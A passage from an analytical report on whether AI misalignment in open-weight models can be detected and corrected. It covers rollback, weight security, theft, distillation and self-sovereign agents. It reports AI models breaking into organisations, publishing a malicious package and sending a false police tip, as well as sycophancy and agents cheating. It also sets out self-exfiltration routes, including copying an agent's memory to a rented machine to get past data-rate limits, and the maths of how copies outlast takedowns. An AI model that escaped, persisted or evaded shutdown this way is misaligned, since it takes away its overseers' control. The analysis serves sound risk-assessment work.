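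*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) has since introduced the first such watermark designed to survive merging, and tested it on repeated merges and on mixtures of several fine-tuned models. But people also change models in other ways, and an agent's actions may leave little text to examine. Investigators can also look for a fingerprint, a distinctive feature of a model's weights or answers that its derivatives may inherit. Either method could link an act to a family of models, but neither would reveal who was running the copy or whether the harmful aim came from that person or from the model.

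The people affected could still notice misbehaviour, but their record in 2026 is discouraging. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the break-ins, and the police had not noticed the false tip. Automated defences did better in one case, when the public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package removed it after about an hour. Such defences work equally well against an open-weight model, because they react to the harmful act whether or not anyone knows an AI was behind it. For the same reason, they may stop an attack without anyone learning more about the model.

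Public incident databases can collect such cases, but only after someone recognises and reports them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs one such database. Its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an automated summary of news about Anthropic's own disclosures. If the same events had involved private copies of an open model, no developer would have had transcripts to disclose, and the database would probably have had no entry.

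Incidents involving closed models can indirectly warn of how open models might misbehave. Anthropic simulated the summer's incidents to test its other models, and an outside researcher could build similar tests for an open model without asking permission. If a user kept a full transcript of an incident and shared it, researchers with the same weights could rerun the incident from any point, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

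But results from one model are a poor substitute for monitoring another. In Anthropic's main simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The same company released all three models within months of one another. The difference could easily be larger between a Claude model and another developer's open-weight model that an unknown third party has fine-tuned.

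## What do rollback and weight security contribute once the weights are public?

Monitoring protects people only if someone can act on the results. A developer with the only copies of a model can return every user to an earlier version, and weight security preserves that ability by keeping others from copying the model. If one copy gets out, the developer can no longer roll back the people who use it.

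### Withdrawing a closed model

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is an example of a fast rollback. OpenAI said the update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April. Automated tests and trials with a sample of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off. By Sunday, user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

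Rollback suited this fault because the fault was common and easy to see, and the earlier version was clearly better. A hidden goal might be rare and hard to see, and the earlier version might share it. Anthropic counted Claude Opus 4.6's similarity to Opus 4.5 in its favour because Opus 4.5 had a good record. If that record proved misleading, the similarity would make Opus 4.5 a poor model to roll back to.

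Anthropic's February argument assumes that a few unambiguous sabotage attempts could be enough for the company to restrict or modify the model. But according to an appendix on responses to strange behaviour, staff are less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe than a major problem. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations would catch a misaligned model, but it expected them to catch blatant cases and perhaps not subtle ones. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 would also have involved Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all offered it through their cloud services.

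The break-ins of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of that assumption. Anthropic later switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations, and its next model, Mythos 5.1, was much less willing to take severely harmful actions in simulations. But the company does not seem to have withdrawn the weights behind most of the harmful actions in the British test. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 with more filters. AWS's data retention documentation still lists rules for Fable 5, which suggests customers can still use it.

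Anthropic judged that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises. On that reading, the break-ins were not the unambiguous sabotage that the February argument refers to. The reading is defensible, but Anthropic has a strong incentive to prefer it because it relies on Claude for much of its own work.

### Correcting a model that others have downloaded

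The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that this works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, and many have little reason to. A firm that fine-tuned the faulty weights would have to fine-tune the corrected ones and test the result to remove a fault it may never have seen. Other users may prefer the old behaviour or never hear about the correction.

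There is no reliable way to count the faulty copies that remain, because private copies don't report to anyone. Download figures record how often people fetched a file, not whether they still use it. A simple model gives a sense of the problem. Let *s* be the share of copies whose owners never update, and *a* the share of the other faulty copies that owners replace each month. After *t* months,

share still faulty = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)^*t*

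If *s* is 20% and *a* is 30%, both invented figures, 29% of copies are still faulty after six months and 21% after a year. Better publicity could speed up the decline, but the share never falls below 20% unless some of the people who would never have updated do so. Closed developers also keep old versions in service, and Anthropic's February inventory included several "legacy" models, but Anthropic can withdraw them.

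Warnings are another option, but they can backfire when misalignment is rare. Owners need a description of the trigger to check whether their own copies are affected, but an attacker could use the same description to set off the behaviour in any uncorrected copy. An embargo like the one on Z.ai's list of software flaws would help less, because some copies will never get the fix.

Hosting sites can stop offering the weights, which reduces new downloads but does not affect existing copies. To be thorough, they would also have to find and remove derivatives. Hugging Face listed 40 altered versions of GLM-5.3, so it would have to remove at least 41 entries, and people also share models on other sites such as ModelScope. Methods for tracing derivatives to their original model could help sites decide what to remove and whom to warn, though Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat these methods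 with some effort.

A commercial host comes closest to performing a real rollback, because it can replace the weights for all its customers at once. Customers who object can still download the old version and run it themselves.

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Red means the risk is unacceptable and the developer should suspend or postpone the release. If a model enters the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can no longer suspend the release, so Tse and colleagues turn to "ecosystem-level responses". These could include measures described elsewhere in the framework, such as identity checks and usage monitoring by distribution platforms, shared warnings, joint responses to incidents, and stronger defences for likely targets. These measures can make the model harder to get or limit the damage it does, but they can't withdraw it.

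Tse and colleagues want developers to be more cautious before releasing weights, because later corrections will be incomplete. A capability that would be tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one, so open models should have a lower threshold for concern.

Encryption might eventually restore some control. In one early proposal, a model would run only after authorised decryption, which could let a developer disable a faulty version by refusing authorisation. Nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model. A model that needed its developer's continuing permission to run would also lack much of what people want from open weights. Anyone who saved a decrypted copy could ignore the restriction.

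### Keeping the weights in

Weight security has to stop both human thieves and the model itself. Anthropic listed ten notable controls in February. Some limit who can reach the weights. For example, a second employee must approve access, staff log in with hardware keys from approved devices, and privileged accounts have to log in again every hour. Others restrict where the weights can be stored and how fast data can leave the network. A central system monitors for unusual activity.

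The rate limit is useful because the weights take up several terabytes. For illustration, a thief could copy two terabytes in about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but would need more than two days at ten megabytes per second. The slower rate gives staff much more time to notice.

Some controls work better against people than against the model. A hardware key stops an outsider with a stolen password, but it does little against an agent that is already running in an employee's account. Requiring a second person to approve access and limiting outgoing data are more useful against such an agent.

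Anthropic also said that its security was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It expected to give Opus 4.6 no more access than a single insider has, unless it added further safeguards. Anthropic therefore does not claim that its security would stop an agent with as much access as some of those insiders, though Opus 4.6 was probably much less able to exploit that access than a skilled employee.

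In the self-exfiltration pathway, a model copies its own weights or another model's to an outside server, sets up the software it needs, and pays for or steals enough computing power to keep running. Anthropic thought that getting out would require a fairly small number of highly suspicious actions, but that staying in operation would involve sustained work on complex tasks, probably near or beyond the limits of what Opus 4.6 can do.

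The table lists the five factors that Anthropic thought reduced the risk. The last column is an inference about an open-weight model of similar ability.

| Factor | Anthropic's rating | Anthropic's reasoning | After open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal use | Moderate | The model would probably reveal its plan in its reasoning and fail visibly | Only the person running a copy might see an attempt |
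| Lack of propensity | Moderate | No sign of a hidden goal that would lead it to leave | Still relevant to unaltered copies, weaker for derivatives |
| Limited stakes | Moderate | Even a successful escape would be fairly unlikely to lead to catastrophe | Much more of the case depends on it |
| Security on the weights | Weak | Specific measures make copying harder | No longer relevant to the published model |
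| Weak ability to support itself | Weak | It might run out of money or break down | Still relevant, until models improve |

Weight security was only a weak factor, which is surprising because the same report lists the difficulty of copying out the weights among the claims its conclusions depend on. The two positions are compatible if security helps mainly by making attempts fail, because monitors can then catch the failed attempts. Anthropic cites "high odds of detection" in its summary of this pathway, and writes in the detailed account that monitors would more likely than not catch a failed attempt. Anthropic also argued that the benefit of catching the model might outweigh the harm if an attempt succeeded.

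Thezvi rejected the equivalent reasoning in the August report. He was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping, and he saw no reason to assume the damage would be limited if Model 2, the company's strongest internal system, got out. His second objection is stronger for later models than for Opus 4.6. By April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as better at working around restrictions because of its skill in software and cybersecurity.

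### Escape when the weights are already outside

Open release removes the barrier to escape, but it also removes much of what a model could gain by escaping, because copies already run on computers that the developer does not control. A model whose only aim was to preserve its weights would have little left to do.

An agent with other aims could still benefit from an independent copy. Copies that other people run follow different instructions and work on their own users' tasks. A particular agent is distinguished by its memory, its instructions and any accounts or money it can use. To set up a second version of itself outside its owner's control, the agent could rent a machine, download the public weights and send over its memory and instructions as a few pages of text. A limit on outgoing data meant to stop transfers of terabytes would not slow this down. The download would not attract attention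 either, since Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month.

Open release therefore removes a warning sign as well as a barrier. When a closed model tries to copy out its weights, its developer has strong evidence that something is wrong, but starting another copy of an open model is normal behavior for an agent, and its owner may have asked for it. Losing this warning sign is a particular problem when the misalignment depends on context, because the dangerous goal may come from the agent's memory or instructions, which are easy to send to the new copy.

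Without the barrier, the case for low risk depends mainly on whether the model is inclined to act this way and how much harm it could do. If an escaped Opus 4.6 would probably do limited harm, that is some reason to expect the same of an open model with similar abilities. The public release of a model as strong as Model 2 should also worry anyone who shares thezvi's view of that model. The comparison is not exact, because an escaped model has already acted against its developer, while most downloaded copies do what their users ask.

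Weight security is still useful to a developer that publishes some of its models, because it protects the ones that are not yet public, including from agents that run on the published ones. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of further testing, and a leak during that time would have made them public before Z.ai could make the final decision.

### Theft turns a closed model into a decentralised one

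A developer can also lose control of a closed model through theft. In February, Anthropic said its security should make theft difficult for most criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It did not claim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or roughly ten other groups with comparable resources.

According to ai.rud.is, the August report says that no frontier developer can currently stop state attackers who use new methods. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because it uses computing from more providers, whose security varies, and because attackers are improving as models do. As the company closes other ways to get a model without safeguards, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

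Stolen access is much easier to deal with than stolen weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Claude models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the models after Anthropic cut off the key.

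Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on high-risk tasks. Its defences include shortening the explanations Claude writes between steps. These defences clearly reduced how much attackers gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. A distilled model is a new model, so findings about Claude's alignment are weak evidence about its alignment.

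The effect of theft on an assessment can be written as

overall risk = (1 − *t*) × risk under control + *t* × risk after theft

where *t* is the chance of theft. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 while the developer keeps control and 20 in 1,000 after a theft. With a 5% chance of theft, the overall risk is about 1.95 in 1,000, nearly double the figure for a model that nobody steals. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an unlikely theft can account for half the risk if an assessment relies heavily on control.

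Theft could be better or worse than open release. Far fewer people would have the model, at least at first. But outside researchers could not study it, defenders could not use it to find their own weaknesses, and the developer might not know that a copy existed. A thief skilled enough to break into a well-defended company could also probably remove the model's refusals easily.

Anthropic made its version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals partly to measure the risk if someone stole the model. That version was significantly more willing to cooperate with instructions that described it as having already copied out its weights. The February case against self-exfiltration rested partly on a newly independent copy needing a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) or a similar trigger before it cooperated, but a thief who had removed the refusals might not need one.

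Anthropic's reports allow for theft more fully in some areas than in others. For chemical and biological weapons, the company tests models with reduced refusals, and it judged that its weaker models would add little risk even if attackers had full access to them. Its sabotage assessment has no equivalent, since none of the eight pathways begins with someone stealing the weights, and the discussion of self-exfiltration mentions thieves only as a source of misuse. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report included a separate pathway for leaks that sabotage the developer, but the company dropped it from the February list.

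The February report says that newly discovered weaknesses in security could undermine its conclusions. A theft of the weights would presumably count, but the company could revise the assessment only after discovering the theft.

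## What is left to assess when an AI agent has no operator?

Nobody decides what a self-sovereign agent works on or has the power to switch it off, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights can still do both. The agent earns money, pays for the computers it runs on and keeps going even if the person who launched it loses interest. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such agents are a near-term possibility but accepts that no complete example exists yet.

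An agent can lack an operator without being misaligned. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a newsletter essay, distinguishes the two. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were rogue because nobody had approved what they did, but they were still running on OpenAI's computers and someone could have shut them down. A self-sovereign agent might obey the law and sell useful work, yet no single shutdown would stop it.

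### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues list four defining properties:

- operational independence: the agent works without real-time human oversight;
- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor;
- persistence: it can move or copy itself between providers, so no single party can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability: it changes its strategies or tools as conditions change.

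The definition does not require the agent to be conscious or have its own goals. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that keep the objective their developer gave them, such as earning revenue. They describe four levels on the way to full self-sovereignty.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts | The sponsor ends the process or cancels the accounts |
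| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn at least what it spends | The host shuts down its machine, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own tools and code to keep earning | Nothing that one party can do alone |

### Can an agent pay its own way?

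An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period covers its operating cost over the same period:

expected revenue ≥ running the model + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for MiniMax M2.5. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. On these figures, an agent might make a surplus of nearly $5 a day before other costs.

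This proves very little. The cost comes from one system and the revenue from another, so nobody has shown a single agent with both. The revenue figure covers one week, and people are less likely to post about agents that earned nothing. A few dollars a day in fees or hosting would wipe out the surplus. The agent also earned about ten cents a post, through a platform that could have stopped paying it at any time.

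The Remote Labor Index gives better evidence. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as 3D models and advertisements, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. Qu and colleagues quote an outdated best score of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026) gave the figure as 16.1% in July in *Import AI 464*.

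According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project is worth $632.60. If Fable 5 took projects at random and clients paid only for acceptable work, it would earn about $100 per attempt at its success rate of 15.8%. The testers let it spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent that much every time, it would lose about $50 per attempt and would need a success rate of about 24% to break even. Its actual costs were probably lower, because the testers set the limit high enough for most projects to finish within it.

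Project values also vary widely around the average. Half the projects are worth $200 or less, and at the same success rate a $200 project would earn only about $32 per attempt. An agent could earn more by sticking to work it is good at, but it would also have to find and deal with clients, which the index does not test.

Newer models still have clear limits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. An agent could cover its costs without being a good employee, since one profitable niche would be enough. But the three highest scorers on the Remote Labor Index are all closed models, so an agent that used one of them would depend on a company that could close its account, at least until open-weight models could earn as much.

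### Copies against takedowns

To reach level 3, an agent has to start new copies faster than hosts remove the old ones. Qu and colleagues write this as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where each λ is a rate, such as copies per month. This condition depends on the agent's profits because copies cost money. Suppose an agent makes the $4.57 a day implied by the two figures above and gives each new copy a week's running costs, $168, to start with. It would need 37 days to save for one copy. The line would then shrink if hosts removed each copy more often than once every 37 days on average. With ten times the surplus, the agent could afford a new copy in less than four days, and hosts would have to act much faster.

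Even an agent that meets the condition may die out through bad luck. If copies start and stop independently at steady rates, the chance that a line beginning with *k* copies eventually disappears is

(takedown rate ÷ spawn rate)^*k*

Suppose each copy starts an average of six others a year, and hosts remove copies at a rate of five per copy per year. A line that begins with one copy has an 83% chance of dying out, while a line that begins with ten has a 16% chance. These figures assume that the copies are fully independent, which is unlikely. They may share a host, a payment service or a software flaw, so a single ban could remove most of them at once.

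### Locking out the person who launched it

Some developers deliberately give up control of their agents. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people who had worked with blockchain-based agents and analysed ten recorded talks. The main motive was to gain the trust of people who put money into an agent, who worry less when its developer can't take the money or tamper with the agent.

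A blockchain, one of two technologies that make this possible, is a shared record that many computers maintain together. Programs on it run as written, and the people who wrote them may be unable to withdraw them. Anyone with the right cryptographic key can also spend the money in a blockchain wallet without a bank checking who they are.

AI models need too much computation to run on a blockchain, so developers use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read or change. An agent can keep its keys there. One developer told Hu and colleagues that he had no access to his own agent's email or Twitter account. He also described less restrictive systems, in which one key holder, or several people acting together, can still approve updates.

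In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine what happens to an AI agent when its owner dies or loses the key. The agent freezes when its wallet is empty and restarts if anyone adds money, even decades later. The paper is speculative design based on a fictional technical standard from 2035, so it is not evidence that such agents are common. Its useful point is that no one corrects the agent once the owner is gone, while market pressure still favors behavior that earns money.

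### What the real examples depended on

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey, began posting on Twitter in 2024. It received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its fans launched a cryptocurrency that was briefly worth $1 billion. Hu and colleagues describe the chatbot as managing its own wallet, but they also report that Ayrey considered creating a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with trustees to guide its development. That plan would make little sense if he had no influence over the assets or the chatbot.

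Spore.fun comes closer to the definition. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and breed successors. Hu and Fangting cite a study that found that some agents survived, others died out, and behaviour diverged among their descendants. Some agents' ideologies diverged just from exposure to social media. An audit of the first agent would therefore have been a poor guide to its descendants, even if nobody had deliberately retrained them.

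Spore.fun's agents still depend on the cloud network Phala, the token service Pump.fun and the social networks where they find an audience. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents have only one source of income, usually selling novelty cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

Counts of blockchain agents can also mislead. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a registry that gives agents a public identity and found that most registered identities never became active agents. On the Ethereum blockchain, 53% of registered identities had no link to the agent's details.

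### Would such agents stay rare?

Sceptics doubt that giving an agent its own wallet changes much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that such an agent still relies on models and servers that other people can shut down. Cloud providers can close its accounts, honest work may not cover its costs, and a developer who wants to make money has reason to keep control of the agent.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread across several providers and countries. It could also survive on one profitable type of work, or run only when work was available, and falling costs would make this easier. They argue that a developer might even earn more by giving up control, because no single platform could then ruin the agent. Some people may not care about profit, and Hyperdimensional's author has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents. Qu and colleagues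 think that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", and that even a few such agents could do serious damage, as early botnets did.

They are probably right that central control cannot rule out every such agent. But how many there are matters a great deal to an assessment, because ten agents with limited funds pose a different risk from ten million. They also expect developers to start by taking a share of the profits, for example through a wallet that the developer shares with all the copies, so the first agents would probably not be fully detached. A developer could stop the copies from using that wallet by emptying it, and investigators might trace the developer through the payments.

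Qu and colleagues expect crime to pay better than honest work in some cases, as does Hyperdimensional. If honest work barely covers an agent's costs, a disproportionate share of the agents that survive may be those that turned to fraud. Difficult economic conditions could therefore make self-sovereign agents rarer but more harmful on average.

An investigator who cannot find such an agent's developer may also never learn whether the agent is misaligned. It is misaligned if the developer told it to make money and it took up phishing on its own initiative, but it is a tool for misuse if the developer wanted it to commit fraud.

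### Which of the five tools still work?

Before deployment, auditors can examine the underlying model and the agent's initial set-up. Sealed hardware has an advantage over an ordinary download because it can prove that the code running inside matches a known version. If the proof also covered the weights, outsiders could check that they were dealing with the model the auditors had tested. Once the agent rewrote itself, the proof would show only that the tested version was no longer running.

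A careful developer could release an agent in stages, starting it with little money, keeping the power to change it for several months, and giving up the last key only if it behaved well. After that, the developer would have no more stages to withhold.

No operator reads the agent's reasoning, and sealed hardware may hide it from everyone else. People can still see its public posts and its payments on a public blockchain, though these may not reveal what it is trying to do. If the agent pays to use a model through an API, the model's provider may have the best remaining view of its behaviour.

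**Rollback.** Nobody can return an agent that runs on downloaded weights to an earlier version unless its design allows it, though the supplier of a closed model can cut an agent off. A level 4 agent would have its own rollback system, which would reverse changes that hurt its performance. Qu and colleagues suggest judging performance by measures such as profit, failures and bans, so the agent would keep a change that made it more deceptive if the deception was profitable and nobody noticed. The agent's payments are also hard to undo because completed blockchain transactions are final, as *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) stresses.

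**Weight security** has no purpose if the agent runs on public weights. Sealed hardware uses similar protections for the opposite purpose, to keep people away from an agent they may need to stop.

An assessor can still study the model's tendencies, the agent's initial set-up, its ability to earn money and its dependence on suppliers. Anthropic treated a model's limited ability to support itself as a weak reason for reassurance about self-exfiltration, but for an agent with no operator, this limit becomes one of the main reasons for reassurance.

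### Training on many owners' computers

Most agents, with or without an operator, run on a model that one organisation trained. That could change if many people trained a model together on their own computers. The main obstacle is that the machines have to keep exchanging updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that a simple approach over internet connections would take 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters. Newer methods greatly reduce the data the machines need to send.

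*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained in a run that anyone could join without approval. It was the largest model from such a run when it was announced in March 2026. More than 70 independent participants took part, according to TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed*. The model was far from the frontier. It scored about as well on a general-knowledge test as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). *Agora* (2026) describes a later public run that finished in June and produced a model with only 8 billion parameters.

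Shared training can make weight security impossible from the start. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme in which every participant has a local copy of the weights. *SoK* also warns that a permanent public record helps auditors but cannot by itself stop a participant from corrupting the training.

Shared training can still have an accountable organisation. The company Pluralis organised the *Agora* run, admitted only its own machines for the first 5,000 steps and tracked which data each training machine used. Auditors could question Pluralis about the design and the records, but it could not vouch for everything that happened on other people's computers.

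### Groups of agents with different owners

Accountability can also be missing when every agent has an owner. Hyperdimensional predicts that agents built on different companies' models will work together in groups spread over dozens of cloud providers. Nobody would be accountable for such a group as a whole, even if each owner could answer for their own agent.

An agent may also behave differently in a group than it does alone. Redwood Research argues that copies of a model can pick up bad behaviour from shared code or memory files. This argument may extend to agents built on different models if they read one another's work.

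Suppose, as an invented example, that a model cheats on 1% of its tasks when it works alone, but on 50% after it has seen a teammate cheat. If a fifth of the agents in a group have seen a teammate cheat, the group will cheat on about 11% of its tasks. An assessor who tested the model only on its own would expect 1%.

An auditor could test for this by placing a model among teammates that cheat. It would be much harder to predict which agents the model will meet after release, especially if other people own them and can change them at any time.

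## Does open release raise the risk of misalignment or only make it harder to assess?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to notice and correct misaligned behaviour. People disagree about whether open release also makes serious harm more likely. It might leave the risk unchanged and only make it harder to see. It might raise the risk, because some people will modify the model carelessly or give it too much power, or lower it, if outsiders who study the weights find faults that the developer missed. Much of the debate is about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

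### Lack of evidence or lack of sight?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They will add it if such evidence appears. Their claim compares open with closed release, so it would hold even if closed models were just as hard to control. The break-ins of summer 2026 give it some support, since the models behind them were closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

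The omission is only partial. The framework adopts a set of "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, including loss of control, from Concordia AI's earlier framework. It also lists, among possible accidents, two ways misalignment could spread. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safety training, and a flaw in a popular base model can reach everything people build on it. One such flaw it mentions is an ability to game post-release monitoring.

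How much the lack of evidence should count depends on whether evidence would have come to light. Let *p* be someone's initial estimate of the chance that open release adds serious danger, and *v* the chance that such a danger, if real, would have produced recognised evidence by now. If no evidence has appeared, the estimate should become

*p*(1 − *v*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)]

With *p* at 30%, the estimate falls to 4% if *v* is 90%, but only to 28% if *v* is 10%. For most kinds of misbehaviour by open models, *v* is probably low. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own transcripts, and no developer has transcripts of what downloaded copies do. Tse and colleagues themselves write that decentralised release makes it harder to track how people use a model and identify all its risks.

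For a catastrophe, *v* is much higher, because people would notice one even without logs. The record is therefore good evidence that open models have not yet caused a disaster through loss of control, but weak evidence about the smaller acts and near misses that might come first.

### Does further training make misalignment more likely?

Open release almost certainly makes it more likely that some copy of a model is misaligned. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to lack safeguards, which anyone can find by searching for words such as "uncensored". Most are probably just more obedient, rather than misaligned. But if ordinary fine-tuning accidentally made one model in a thousand broadly misaligned, about seven of the 7,000 would be, and the chance that none were would be below 0.1%.

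A user is instead concerned with whether the copy they are running is misaligned, and the evidence on this is mixed. Narrow training can produce broad misalignment, but Anthropic's lightly altered versions of Claude showed at most modest changes. The total harm depends on how often training causes misalignment and how much power people give the affected copies, and nobody has measured either for open models in general use.

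Closed models also have this problem to some extent. Tse and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can override its safeguards.

### Operators who take no precautions

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most research on keeping AI systems under control assumes that whoever runs the system wants to control it and will take basic precautions. With open models, some operators won't. It also argues that loss of control in open models could be at least as severe as inside a leading company, and much harder to prevent. A company can adopt a new safeguard, but nobody can make every user of a downloaded model adopt it.

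The essay's example is ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous developer set up in 2023 with instructions to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage. Because the harmful aim came from a person, this is a case of misuse, but it shows that someone was willing to launch an agent with no concern for controlling it. The same person could just as easily launch a misaligned agent and ignore the warning signs.

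When the author asked control researchers about this in August 2024, most were much less worried about open models than about the leading companies. They expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in the stronger closed models, which would give the world time to react before open models caught up. The essay raises four objections:

- companies might not report what they found;
- researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious sign;
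- other developers might go on publishing weights anyway;
- governments have not committed themselves to stopping them.

The events of 2026 bear on the first three objections. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose their models' break-ins, which counts against the first, though Anthropic took months to find its own. The second held up better, since Anthropic and outside analysts at first disagreed about whether its incidents were an alignment failure. Developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot kept publishing weights, which only partly confirms the prediction in the third objection, because neither company had reported evidence that its own model would behave the same way.

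Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research whose work the essay cites, replied in the comments that the author had conflated how seriously researchers take the possibility of careless operators with how much their technical work focuses on it. He researches techniques that a developer could use to reduce misalignment risk, and he has to assume that the developer is trying to reduce it, since nobody else would use the techniques. He added that making this assumption in his research does not make him confident that all developers will be careful.

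This is a fair defence of his research, but it does not close the gap. The research agenda that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026, with more than 100 contributors, has the same gap in its summary for policymakers. Its priorities for open-weight models mostly concern misuse, and its priorities for loss of control mostly concern developers that use AI to oversee their own AI. Neither focus covers careless operators of misaligned open models.

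Shlegeris's second point matters more for the level of risk. He thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned or controlled models, even if others run misaligned ones without safeguards. The safer models could defend against the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources. If he is right, a careless operator is dangerous mainly when careful operators are not far enough ahead.

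Another commenter thought the only sensible policy was to stop publishing weights before models can do AI research unaided or fully sustain and copy themselves. Someone replied that this would not be enough, because people can draw new abilities out of old weights. Their example was Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. They said that by February 2025 anyone could cheaply train it to reason at length with about 1,000 examples, using a method that had not been available when the model came out. A model could therefore pass every test at release and reach the commenter's threshold later.

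### Openness as an aid to alignment research

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University convened more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the report from that meeting, concludes that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, decentralised mitigation and culturally varied oversight. Independent scrutiny is the most relevant of these to alignment, because outsiders can keep auditing a saved copy of a model for years.

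The argument has since gained many corporate supporters. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control but warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the letter's signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban on open weights and wanted mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic included alignment among the risks to test for.

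Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to a closed one. Thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objected that the letter's safety claims suit open-source software better than open weights. Programmers can find and repair a faulty line of source code, but nobody can read billions of weights in that way. A repaired model also helps only the people who switch to it.

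*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, makes a more detailed case for openness. It considers open models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. The author guesses that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic, but still thinks the benefits would probably be greater. Open weights help outside alignment research and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and the author expects both to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

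The author reaches that conclusion by putting the expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open releases would save as many lives as it took if it lowered that figure by one part in 16,000. Total deaths from the releases would double if they instead raised the figure by the same amount. The conclusion therefore depends on whether openness slightly helps or slightly harms alignment, and no one has measured an effect that small. The author accepts that the benefit is uncertain and declines to campaign for such releases.

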